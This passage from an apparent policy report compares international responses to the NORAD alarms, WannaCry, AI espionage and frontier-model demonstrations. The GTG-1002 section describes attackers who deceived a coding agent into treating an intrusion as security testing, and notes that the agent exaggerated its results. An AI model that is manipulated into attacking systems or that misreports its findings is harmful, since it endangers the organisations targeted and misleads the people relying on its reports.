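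The NORAD alarms were public and came before the proposal, so they could have influenced it, but there is little evidence that they did. The passage that Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote from the 1984 resolution lists misjudgement, miscalculation, misunderstanding and terrorists with nuclear arms, but does not mention faulty computers.

Arms-control diplomacy explains the result better. At their 1985 Geneva summit, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to begin expert talks, which ran alongside the negotiations on missile treaties. Nunn and Warner had wanted a 24-hour watch on events that might lead to a nuclear incident, and a dialogue on doctrine. The two governments agreed only on a channel for notices that other agreements required. FAS's *Protocol I to the Agreement* begins with advance notices of missile launches under the 1971 agreement. The hotline remained the channel for leaders in an emergency.

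Advance notice can stop a warning officer from mistaking a real test launch for an attack, but it doesn't help when a computer fault shows missiles that don't exist. The notice also has to reach the people watching the radar. In January 1995 Norway told the Russian foreign ministry about a research rocket, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews, who raised an alarm. Norway changed its procedures afterwards. Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe that sending the notice through the Russian centre would have avoided the problem. They also describe how American officials made good use of the line on 11 September 2001, though no treaty required it, to tell Moscow that they had raised their alert level because of the terrorist attacks and that Russia was not the target.

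### The American and Chinese understandings of 2024 and 2026

Two more recent understandings concern the safeguard Brown and Muskie relied on, having a person make the decision. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

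President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC about an understanding on military AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

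| | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Trump and Xi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of humans | Control | Involvement |
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" that AI makes, and "major military actions" |
| Written status | In both governments' accounts of the meeting; no treaty | In no written statement after the talks, according to VOA, the US-funded broadcaster |
| Key terms left undefined | "Control" | "Involved", "major" |
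| Monitoring | None | None announced |

The 2026 understanding is much wider, since it would cover conventional war, but its wording is weaker, because an officer who approves a computer's list of targets after a two-second glance is involved in the decision without really controlling it. Bessent also described the scope in two ways, once as every military decision and once as only major operations, which would leave smaller attacks to machines.

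It is uncertain whether China accepts either version. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on China's official news agency, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is a general aim that does not mention weapons or military operations. Xi had also used the phrase before. The Business Times used it in the headline of its report on his White House visit in September, *‘Under human control’* (2026). Without an agreed text, outsiders cannot tell whether Bessent described a more specific private exchange or presented a familiar Chinese phrase as a military commitment.

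### How far anyone could verify them

Neither government could easily check the other's compliance with either understanding. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a person or a program decides to fire. An inspector would need access to the command system, which is among a nuclear state's most secret systems, and the state could change the software after the inspection. The Soviet Union built a backup system, Perimeter, to send launch orders if an attack killed its leaders. More than thirty years after the Soviet Union collapsed, Podvig still says it is unknown how much autonomy Perimeter's operators would have had.

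The 2024 understanding concerns one rare and momentous decision, so published doctrine, exercises and defectors' accounts could provide some indirect evidence of compliance. Checking compliance with the wider understanding would require evidence about thousands of decisions in a war. Armies could log who approved each attack, but they would be reluctant to share the logs and could forge them. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as a major action. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the wider understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

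### Foresight without an AI incident

No known AI incident with nuclear weapons came before either understanding. The first followed a clear proposal. The United States, Britain and France had declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The most likely cause is therefore diplomacy, with some foresight about AI. The promise also required little of leaders, who rarely want to give up this decision. Even the Soviet leadership, which feared a strike that would kill it, did not adopt an idea from the 1980s for fully automatic retaliation, according to Podvig.

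The 2026 understanding is harder to explain. Bessent did not link it to any incident. In his interview he mentioned cyberattacks using Chinese AI models, but as a reason for American companies to stay ahead.

Both governments could nevertheless draw on decades of experience with older computers. The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 support the case for a human check, since people recognised each one as false. They also suggest that a human check is not enough, because each error arose in the information officers received, before anyone had a decision to make. The American declaration of 2022 covered the steps that inform a president's decision and carry it out, but the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on covers only the decision itself. An AI system could therefore supply a false warning without either government breaking the agreement.

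Two other things protected the Soviet Union, and neither understanding guarantees them. Podvig considers the policy of not launching missiles on warning alone perhaps the most important safeguard, because it allowed leaders to wait. Soviet officers also knew that their equipment was unreliable. A warning system that used AI and was nearly always right might be more dangerous in this respect, because its operators would have less practice in doubting it.

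Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its adversaries. He expects deadly AI mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He would rather governments worked out beforehand how such an error could start or prolong a war, and which decisions must stay with people. The 1971 agreement shows why such detail matters. Its negotiators foresaw false warnings, but they wrote about unidentified objects, and the false warning at NORAD eight years later came from a test program.

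## WannaCry and AI-run espionage, where a rival state was blamed

The Chernobyl explosion and the false alarms at NORAD were accidents. When an attack is deliberate and the suspect is a government, other governments have to decide whether to accuse it, and the accusation may affect who cooperates afterwards. In 2017 several governments attributed the WannaCry ransomware to North Korea. In 2025 the American AI company Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using an AI agent to carry out most of an espionage campaign. WannaCry did not involve AI, but it is better documented, and it struck while experts at the United Nations were negotiating how states should behave in cyberspace.

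### A worldwide attack in May 2017

WannaCry is ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. It began spreading on 12 May 2017. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, counts more than 200,000 affected computers in at least 100 countries. MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017) gives more than 300,000 in 150 countries. The lower figure may cover only the first day.

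WannaCry did great damage to Britain's National Health Service (NHS), although it did not target the NHS specifically. Of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England, 34 lost access to devices. Another 46 reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. Staff went back to pen and paper. NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, and in five areas emergency patients had to travel further. Wilkinson and colleagues put the cost to the NHS at £92 million and the worldwide cost at around $8 billion.

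Marcus Hutchins, an independent security researcher, stopped the attack, rather than any government. On the first evening, he bought an internet domain name that the software tried to contact. This set off a kill switch, and WannaCry stopped locking devices.

Most victims could have avoided the damage. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March, and the NHS's technology agency had sent warnings in March and April. According to the National Audit Office, every infected NHS organisation was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Governments could therefore do a lot about the problem at home, and Britain centralised its response to cyber emergencies.

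### The UN talks that failed six weeks later

The UN had been convening groups of governmental experts on the security of computer networks since 2004. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France always took part. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), a legal analysis, describes slow but real progress. In 2013 the experts agreed that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. Segal's *The Development of Cyber Norms at the United Nations Ends in Deadlock* reports that in 2015 they accepted four peacetime norms that Washington had promoted. Under these norms, states should not interfere with each other's critical infrastructure, should not target each other's computer emergency teams, should help other countries investigate attacks, and are responsible for actions that originate from their territory.

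A fifth group, with experts from 25 countries, then had to work out how international law applies. It ended without consensus in June 2017. The European Society of International Law traces the failure to a single paragraph of the draft, on three subjects:

- countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, such as hacking back, that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law;
- the right of self-defence against an armed attack;
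- humanitarian law, which governs how states fight wars.

The American expert wanted clear statements on all three. Markoff (2017) concluded in *Explanation of Position* that the governments resisting them believed they could act in cyberspace without limits. Cuba, the only objector to publish its reasons, feared that the text would equate malicious use of computers with armed attack and legitimise war in cyberspace. *Back to Square One*, from the CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia, names Russia and China as the other opponents. According to The Cipher Brief, both feared that the United States would use the wording to justify retaliation. In a press report archived by News Sniffer, the Russian official Oleg Khramov blamed Western countries for the impasse.

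Attribution was part of the dispute, because a state can hardly retaliate lawfully without knowing who attacked it. Some objectors reportedly pointed out that attribution is difficult. Just Security replies that they confused a factual problem with a legal one. The law already demands care, and a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country itself breaks the law. This is a good legal answer, but it would not reassure a government that expects a stronger state to accuse it wrongly and act before anyone can correct the mistake.

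WannaCry did not cause this breakdown. The UN group had received its mandate in late 2015, and earlier groups had already argued over self-defence. The accusation against North Korea cannot have caused it either, since Washington made the accusation formally only in December, although Segal notes that suspicion had already fallen on a hacking group with apparent North Korean ties. Still, the attack had just harmed both sides of the dispute and did not bring them together, whereas the IAEA's board ordered two treaties within six weeks of Chernobyl. The comparison is a little unfair, because the UN group was finishing an old argument about retaliation and had no instructions to deal with ransomware.

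According to Markoff, the experts had also reached common understandings on how to carry out voluntary norms and confidence-building measures, but these were lost when the dispute over the legal paragraph blocked the whole report. Washington had separated the hotline from the dispute around it in 1962, but nobody did the same for these practical measures in time.

Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the weak international response to WannaCry to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms. That is only part of the explanation, because a forum that included all the main rivals was meeting when the attack happened. They also credit the attack with helping to clarify that states must not target critical infrastructure such as hospitals, but the experts had accepted that norm two years earlier, so WannaCry can at most have given it a memorable example. Governments eventually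 resumed the work through a later UN working group, which reaffirmed the norms and developed them until 2025, when a new global mechanism took over.

### The accusation against North Korea

On 19 December 2017 Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, told a White House briefing that North Korea had directed the WannaCry attack. He said that Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had seen the American analysis and joined the denunciation, and that Microsoft had reached the same conclusion. The evidence, some of it secret, consisted of technical links to earlier North Korean tools, methods and infrastructure. When a reporter suggested that seven months was slow, Bossert answered that a mistake would have hurt the country's reputation and security more than a faster announcement could have helped.

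The accusation had few direct consequences. Bossert admitted that Washington had already used almost every means of pressure on North Korea. He hoped that naming the culprit would persuade companies, and other countries in the region, to stop North Korean hackers from working through them.

Technical agencies had started cooperating much earlier, without needing to know who was responsible. Jeanette Manfra of the US Department of Homeland Security told the same briefing that the first sign of trouble on 12 May came from partners in the Asia-Pacific region, followed by information from Europe. Her staff spoke to internet providers that afternoon and to more than 30 companies by nine in the evening, and published a technical alert to help defenders. A warning within hours was far more useful to a hospital trying to keep its computers running than a joint accusation in December. Manfra credited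 international partnerships with giving the United States time to prepare, and said her department was working to strengthen its ties with cybersecurity centres abroad.

Bossert did not list Russia or China among the governments, although he said that people in both countries "took this one badly". The Hill's *WH* counts Russian and Indian government systems among the victims. Russia, however, could also blame the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to CyberScoop's *White House defends NSA, thanks Microsoft, Facebook for countering North Korean hackers*, the attackers had used code from one of the agency's leaked hacking tools. A reporter at the briefing said that President Putin and Microsoft's Brad Smith had both criticised the agency for keeping software flaws secret. Bossert denied that the NSA was at all to blame. A government that joined the American statement would have been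 endorsing an account that blamed North Korea for the attack and cleared the United States of responsibility for losing the tool.

The turn towards allies also came before the accusation. Segal describes a debate inside the US government about whether to settle rules with adversaries first or to build a coalition of like-minded states that could deter attacks together. In June 2017, just after the UN deadlock, he thought Bossert was signalling a move towards the coalition. The joint statement in December fits that strategy. Washington had probably already decided to work mainly with allies, so it is hard to say that blaming North Korea brought them together.

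### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, describes a campaign by a group the company labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins, in which the attackers stole passwords and other private data. The group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and misled it into treating the job as legitimate security testing.

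This was malicious use in which people and AI divided the work in a new way. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. People approved the important steps, at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion, according to Anthropic's shorter summary. The AI also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

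Outside experts raised two doubts, the first about how much of the work the AI had done. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa found the 90 per cent figure hard to accept and thought the attack was advanced automation directed by humans. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science and AI, thought the account was plausible in many parts but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York universities, considered the attacks trivial but was alarmed that an AI had largely coordinated them. Anthropic corrected one error within a day. Its summary had given a peak speed of thousands of requests per second, and the corrected version gave thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

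The other doubt was about evidence. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the security expert Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other defenders check their own systems. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report a "marketing stunt". According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US senator worried by the report that people seeking "regulatory capture" were playing him. Neither LeCun nor Anthropic was neutral, since he worked for a competitor and Anthropic sells the technology that its report recommends for defence.

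The missing evidence matters more for relations between governments than the exact percentage does. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. But The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, notes that the company did not disclose how it had identified the hackers or which organisations they had targeted. The attribution may well be right, since a company can see a good deal about who uses its accounts, but foreign ministries had almost no evidence with which to judge for themselves. With WannaCry, five governments had at least seen the American analysis before they endorsed it.

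### Beijing's answer and the allies' response

China replied the next day. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said he was not familiar with the details, rejected accusations made without evidence, and said China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law. He did not offer to investigate or ask to see what Anthropic had found.

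Anthropic says it notified affected organisations where appropriate and coordinated with authorities during its investigation. It does not name the authorities, and its report cites no government that shares its view of who was responsible. Washington gathered more public support for its attribution of WannaCry, though agencies may have cooperated privately in Anthropic's case.

Western governments did act together that year over other hacking they attributed to China. In late August 2025 the United States and several partners, including Spain's intelligence service, issued a joint advisory about Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had been targeting networks around the world since at least 2021, in operations known as Salt Typhoon. In reply, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025) called the United States the world's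 largest "hacking empire" and reminded the allies that it had once spied on them. In December Britain sanctioned two China-based companies over cyberattacks. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the UK’s Sanctions on Two China-based Companies* (2025) rejected the sanctions as political manipulation.

China also makes accusations. When the United States indicted 12 Chinese nationals for hacking in March 2025, Lin pointed to two cyberattacks on Chinese firms that a Chinese agency had recently exposed, according to Xinhua's *China rejects U.S. groundless accusations on cyberattack* (2025). Each side usually answers a new accusation by citing its own grievances.

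### Does blame decide who cooperates?

These cases arguably show that blaming a rival state brings allies together but makes rivals less likely to cooperate. Allies already share intelligence, so they can look at the evidence, and they lose little by criticising a state with which they are on bad terms. The accused government has to deny the attack, which makes it harder to negotiate about preventing the next one. The victim also has a reason to hold back, because a useful warning describes the weakness that the attackers exploited, and nobody wants to describe it to the suspected attacker. The UN talks also suggest that governments expecting to be accused will resist rules that make accusations more damaging to them.

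There is better evidence that blaming a rival state brings allies together than that it drives rivals apart. Friendly governments jointly issued the statement on WannaCry and the Salt Typhoon advisory, although their friendships came first. Russia and China were victims of WannaCry, and nobody had accused them of it. If blame for the incident were what divides governments, both had every reason to join in against the culprit. Their absence is easier to explain by existing mistrust.

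The accusation of November 2025 did not prevent an agreement either. Ten months later the United States and China announced a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. A month before the announcement, Beijing was still rejecting American charges against its technology companies, according to Xinhua's *China refutes U.S. allegations aimed at Chinese tech firms* (2026). Bessent complained of cyberattacks with Chinese AI models even after the Shenzhen meeting. Blame probably limits what rivals can agree on more than it prevents agreement. Two governments can promise to warn each other while they trade accusations, but it is hard to see either accepting a rule that lets the other punish it.

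One reply to this whole argument is that criminals and other non-state attackers threaten both sides. A gang with a capable AI agent is as dangerous to a Chinese bank as to an American one. AI strengthens this reply. Anthropic expects that less experienced and poorly funded groups will become able to mount attacks like GTG-1002's, and Ajao, who doubted Anthropic's account of the AI's autonomy, also thinks that off-the-shelf tools have made espionage much easier.

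Rivals have agreed on this point before. Russian and Chinese experts accepted the UN reports of 2013 and 2015, which say that states should seek to ensure that non-state actors do not use their territory for unlawful acts in cyberspace. In June 2017, the same week Segal wrote about the UN deadlock, China and Canada promised not to spy on each other's companies for commercial gain. China had already made similar promises to the United States, Britain and Australia. These commitments were narrow and did not require anyone to accept a right of retaliation.

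However, governments disagree about who counts as a criminal. The United States attributes the hacking operation known as Volt Typhoon to the Chinese state, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry calls it a transnational ransomware group and accuses American agencies of framing China to get larger budgets. Bossert said the hardest part of attribution is finding out who is at the keyboard and on whose behalf, and that North Korea had used intermediaries for WannaCry. The UN reports also said states should not use proxies but provided no way to check, so a state that hires criminals can still join in condemning them.

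WannaCry also suggests that a shared threat may not be enough to make rivals cooperate. For seven months no allied government formally blamed a state, and there were victims on every side, yet no known agreement between the rivals came of it. A common interest in stopping criminals seems to help most when a measure does not require anyone to name the attacker. Examples include the warnings that reached Washington from Asia and Europe on 12 May 2017 and Anthropic's first notices to organisations that GTG-1002 had targeted. Anthropic sent those notices within about ten days of detecting the campaign, some seven weeks before it publicly blamed China.

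## Cooperation prompted by demonstrations, from ChatGPT to Claude Mythos

WannaCry did billions of dollars' worth of damage without bringing rivals together. From 2023, governments responded to AI by signing declarations, founding testing bodies and exchanging warnings, although no AI system had yet caused harm on that scale. They were reacting mainly to demonstrations, so these cases test the claim that governments cooperate only after something has gone wrong.

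### A drug-design model that proposed poisons

In an early demonstration, a 2022 study, researchers modified an AI model that designs medicines. The model proposes new molecules and scores them, normally giving lower scores for predicted toxicity. The researchers reversed this part of the scoring so that the model searched for poisons. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, the model produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures with even higher predicted toxicity.

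The study showed how easily someone could redirect a tool built for medicine. Nobody synthesised or tested the molecules, so it did not establish that the new ones were poisonous. The researchers published the result as a warning and withheld the operational details.

Specialists discussed the study widely, but no international agreement seems to have followed, probably in part because the study exposed no obvious gap in the law. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 already bans developing any toxic chemical as a weapon, including chemicals nobody had thought of then. Politicians and voters would also have found it hard to judge a list of predicted molecules.

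### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, was much less alarming, but anyone could try it. It had 100 million users after two months, according to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) cites a poll in which 58 per cent of American adults had heard of ChatGPT within four months. OpenAI soon released a stronger model, and a prominent open letter called for a pause in training even stronger ones. By late May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified to Congress and warned of human extinction.

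The Option Space calls this a policy window, and Kingdon's account fits, because governments already had earlier work on AI to build on. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had issued a common vision for AI in 2018, and its members had helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. In 2023 the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers by the end of the year. The code recommends testing models for biological threats and for the ability to replicate themselves. Ben Buchanan, then an AI adviser at the White House, said it was "built heavily upon" promises that companies had already made to the Biden administration.

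Britain announced £100 million in early 2023 for a taskforce on the most capable models, and in November it held the summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or unintentional, and said they would work together to understand the risks. The declaration creates no specific duties, which probably made it easier for China to sign. China could join a discussion that Western governments might otherwise have held without it, and did not have to reveal secrets or limit its own actions.

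The AI safety institutes were the more substantial result, because they have staff and budgets and can keep working after ministers lose interest. Britain turned its taskforce into one, and the United States launched its own in the month of the summit. Japan, Canada and South Korea later announced theirs.

No large-scale AI harm preceded this cooperation, so governments do not need an incident to cooperate, at least in forms that demand little of them. The effect of the product is hard to separate from that of the warnings, because the warnings reached a large audience only after millions of people had used the product. The drug-design study had shown a more specific danger but had far less effect, which suggests that public attention matters more to governments than the precision of the evidence.

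### What Seoul and the network added

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, added promises by companies. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. These promises were more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but each company chose its own threshold, and no government committed to enforcing it.

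Several governments also agreed in Seoul that their institutes should cooperate. That autumn, the United States announced an international network whose members included Australia, France and the EU. By August 2025, according to Kraus, several institutes were testing for AI threats together. Governments had moved from a joint statement to shared testing, but the group was narrower because China was not a founding member of the network.

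### The retreat in Paris

The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 was mostly about economic opportunity, and it ended with announcements of more than $100 billion in investment. China signed the summit's statement, but the United States and Britain refused to. The American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety". The statement is separate from the Paris Declaration of November 2026, which followed breaches by AI agents.

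Britain and the United States gave different reasons for refusing. Vance argued that restrictions would paralyse a promising technology. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. If that was its real reason, Britain wanted a text that was firmer on some dangers.

The change went beyond one summit. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Months later its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In June 2025 the G7's leaders issued a statement on AI that does not contain the word "safety".

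Kraus considers the Trump administration a major cause. It objected to foreign rules that cost American companies money, and some Republicans regarded "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy. The administration also wanted to beat China in AI, and in January 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had caused record losses for shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia. Foreign leaders who already had disputes with Washington over trade and defence had good reason to avoid another.

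This cannot explain France, which changed its position before Trump's election. France had proposed that the EU's AI Act cover general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In the meantime, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former minister for digital affairs, warned that the cost of complying could put the company out of business. At about the same time as it opposed the rules, France signed a declaration about catastrophic harm at the Bletchley summit.

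The lack of a disaster probably made the retreat easier. Kraus lists AI's record of success among the causes of the retreat, and companies could argue more convincingly for lighter rules while their products were popular and had caused no catastrophe. But competition with China and the change of government in the United States would have made cooperation difficult even after an accident. Some practical work continued, including a memorandum between the British and Canadian institutes and a first dialogue on AI between Britain and China.

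### What British testers found in Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company did not release it to the public. According to Reuters' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (2026), Anthropic gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive programme, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

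The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden marker. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time at expert level, where no model had completed any exercise before April 2025. The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

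The simulation was easier than a real attack because it had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

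Sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, one of their arguments was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. That is a fair objection to treating Mythos as unique, but if two companies had reached this level, keeping one model private would not protect anyone for long. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that both models had substantially exceeded the institute's forecast, which it had revised in February to have cyber ability doubling every 4.7 months instead of every eight.

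### How regulators and security agencies responded

Finance officials were among the first to react, with separate but very similar measures in each country. In early April the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank heads to an urgent meeting. Canadian bank executives met their regulators shortly afterwards, according to GDN Online. South Korea's financial supervisor met security officers from financial firms. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Mythos Leads Global Bank Regulators to Call For Increased Vigilance* reports that Singapore's monetary authority told firms to look for weaknesses and install security updates promptly.

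Joint action took longer. Mythos came up often at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which brought ministers and central bankers to Washington in mid-April. But the French economy ministry (2026) does not mention AI in its account of the G7 finance meeting on 16 April, which dealt with the Middle East, critical minerals and Ukraine.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions, moved faster. Claims Journal (2026) reported on 20 April that the FSB was collecting its members' information about Mythos to share among regulators and central banks. Some officials worried that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to the model. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, who heads the FSB's main committee on risks, said,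 "There is no immediate cyber attack, there is no immediate crisis".

Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, later asked Anthropic to brief the finance ministries and central banks of the G20, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*. The plan was unusual because the G20, unlike the G7, includes China and Russia, and most of the other cooperation on Mythos took place among American allies.

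The G7's finance ministers discussed the matter in Paris in May. Their communiqué (G7, 2026) noted that their Cyber Expert Group was mapping the cyber risks and opportunities of AI and would, where appropriate, improve information sharing "in light of the recent developments regarding frontier AI models". The ministers did not name Mythos in it, but Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, did when she explained the agreement to reporters (Mondo Visione, *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers*, 2026). Her statement is good evidence that the demonstration caused the agreement, though the ministers had agreed only to give an existing group more work. A second communiqué, issued after consultations with Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea, has no passage on frontier models.

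The G7 had also been preparing for a cyberattack for years. The Bank of Canada (2026) describes an exercise in which finance ministries, central banks and supervisors rehearsed a large attack on all seven countries. It built on a similar exercise in 2024, two years before Mythos. The ministers could react within six weeks partly because they already had a suitable group, much as governments had the IAEA after Chernobyl.

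On 22 June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The heads of the agencies predicted that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months. They urged company leaders to install updates faster, deal with unsupported systems and restrict access to important ones. They acknowledged that this advice was not new, only more urgent. Most of it could have helped WannaCry's victims in 2017. The statement places no new obligation on companies or on the five governments.

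### The G7 at Evian and the dispute over access

After the finance meeting in May, Adnkronos' *G7 Finance Chiefs Worried over Impacts of Middle East Crisis* (2026) reported that the G7 would prepare specific countermeasures against AI-assisted cyberattacks before its leaders met in June. The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), published on 17 June at Evian in France, contains no such countermeasures. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to keep discussing the opportunities and risks of AI. They asked the Cyber Expert Group to improve information sharing and identify best practices, in almost the same words as in May. They also encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement.

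Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes another commitment from Evian, to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. This could lead to shared testing if members carry it out. Bitter thinks the summit's digital commitments were few but substantive. That seems generous, because they are requests to keep talking and exchange information.

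By then, a dispute over access had overtaken the original concern. On 12 June, President Trump ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, citing national security. Anthropic responded by disabling two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The company said it did not believe the government's concern, a potential security issue, justified the measure (Newsday, 2026). European institutions had limited access even before the order. S&P Global found that eurozone banks still could not use Mythos Preview on 8 May.

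At Evian the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models. According to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, French President Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment. Altman, a guest at the leaders' lunch, urged the governments not to cede their responsibilities to companies like his.

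Unlike the fallout from Chernobyl, Mythos had an ability that governments wanted as well as feared, because a bank that can search its software with such a model may find the flaws before an attacker does. The G7 therefore focused much of its effort on how allies could obtain the technology, partly to defend themselves against rivals such as China. This may well make allied banks safer, but it gives China little reason to accept limits and some reason to develop an equivalent model quickly.

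Later in the summer it became harder to separate the effect of Mythos from that of real incidents. On 31 August the Financial Stability Board (2026) published a letter in which Bailey called on governments to support the safe release of models "as a priority". Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* notes that his two previous letters had focused on other dangers. But Mythos alone cannot explain the change, because by then models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reportedly hacked outside organisations, as PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* points out.

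### Do agreements based on demonstrations fade sooner?

The Bletchley consensus lasted about fifteen months, while the nuclear conventions of 1986 are still in force. The Option Space shows representatives of the conventions' parties holding an eleventh meeting in 2022. The conventions impose legal duties, and the IAEA's permanent staff helps to run them, whereas a government could abandon the spirit of the Bletchley Declaration without breaking any binding commitment. These differences in form make the comparison misleading as evidence that agreements fade sooner if nobody has been harmed.

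Older cases suggest that the form of an agreement matters at least as much as what prompted it. Fukushima did great harm but led only to a non-binding action plan. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents between the United States and the Soviet Union came from foresight, and it was still in use when the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers took over its launch notices in 1987.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is another counterexample. Scientists described the danger in 1974, but industry lobbying delayed regulation for about a decade. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 made the issue urgent, although the main concern was still future harm to human health. Every country has since ratified the treaty, and the world has phased out 98 per cent of the substances compared with 1990. The Option Space attributes this partly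 to the treaty's design, which combined trade sanctions, money for developing countries and limits that governments could tighten later. The chemical company DuPont also had profitable substitutes to sell and came to support regulation. However, the hole was measurable damage, and no AI test has given governments evidence that is so hard to dispute.

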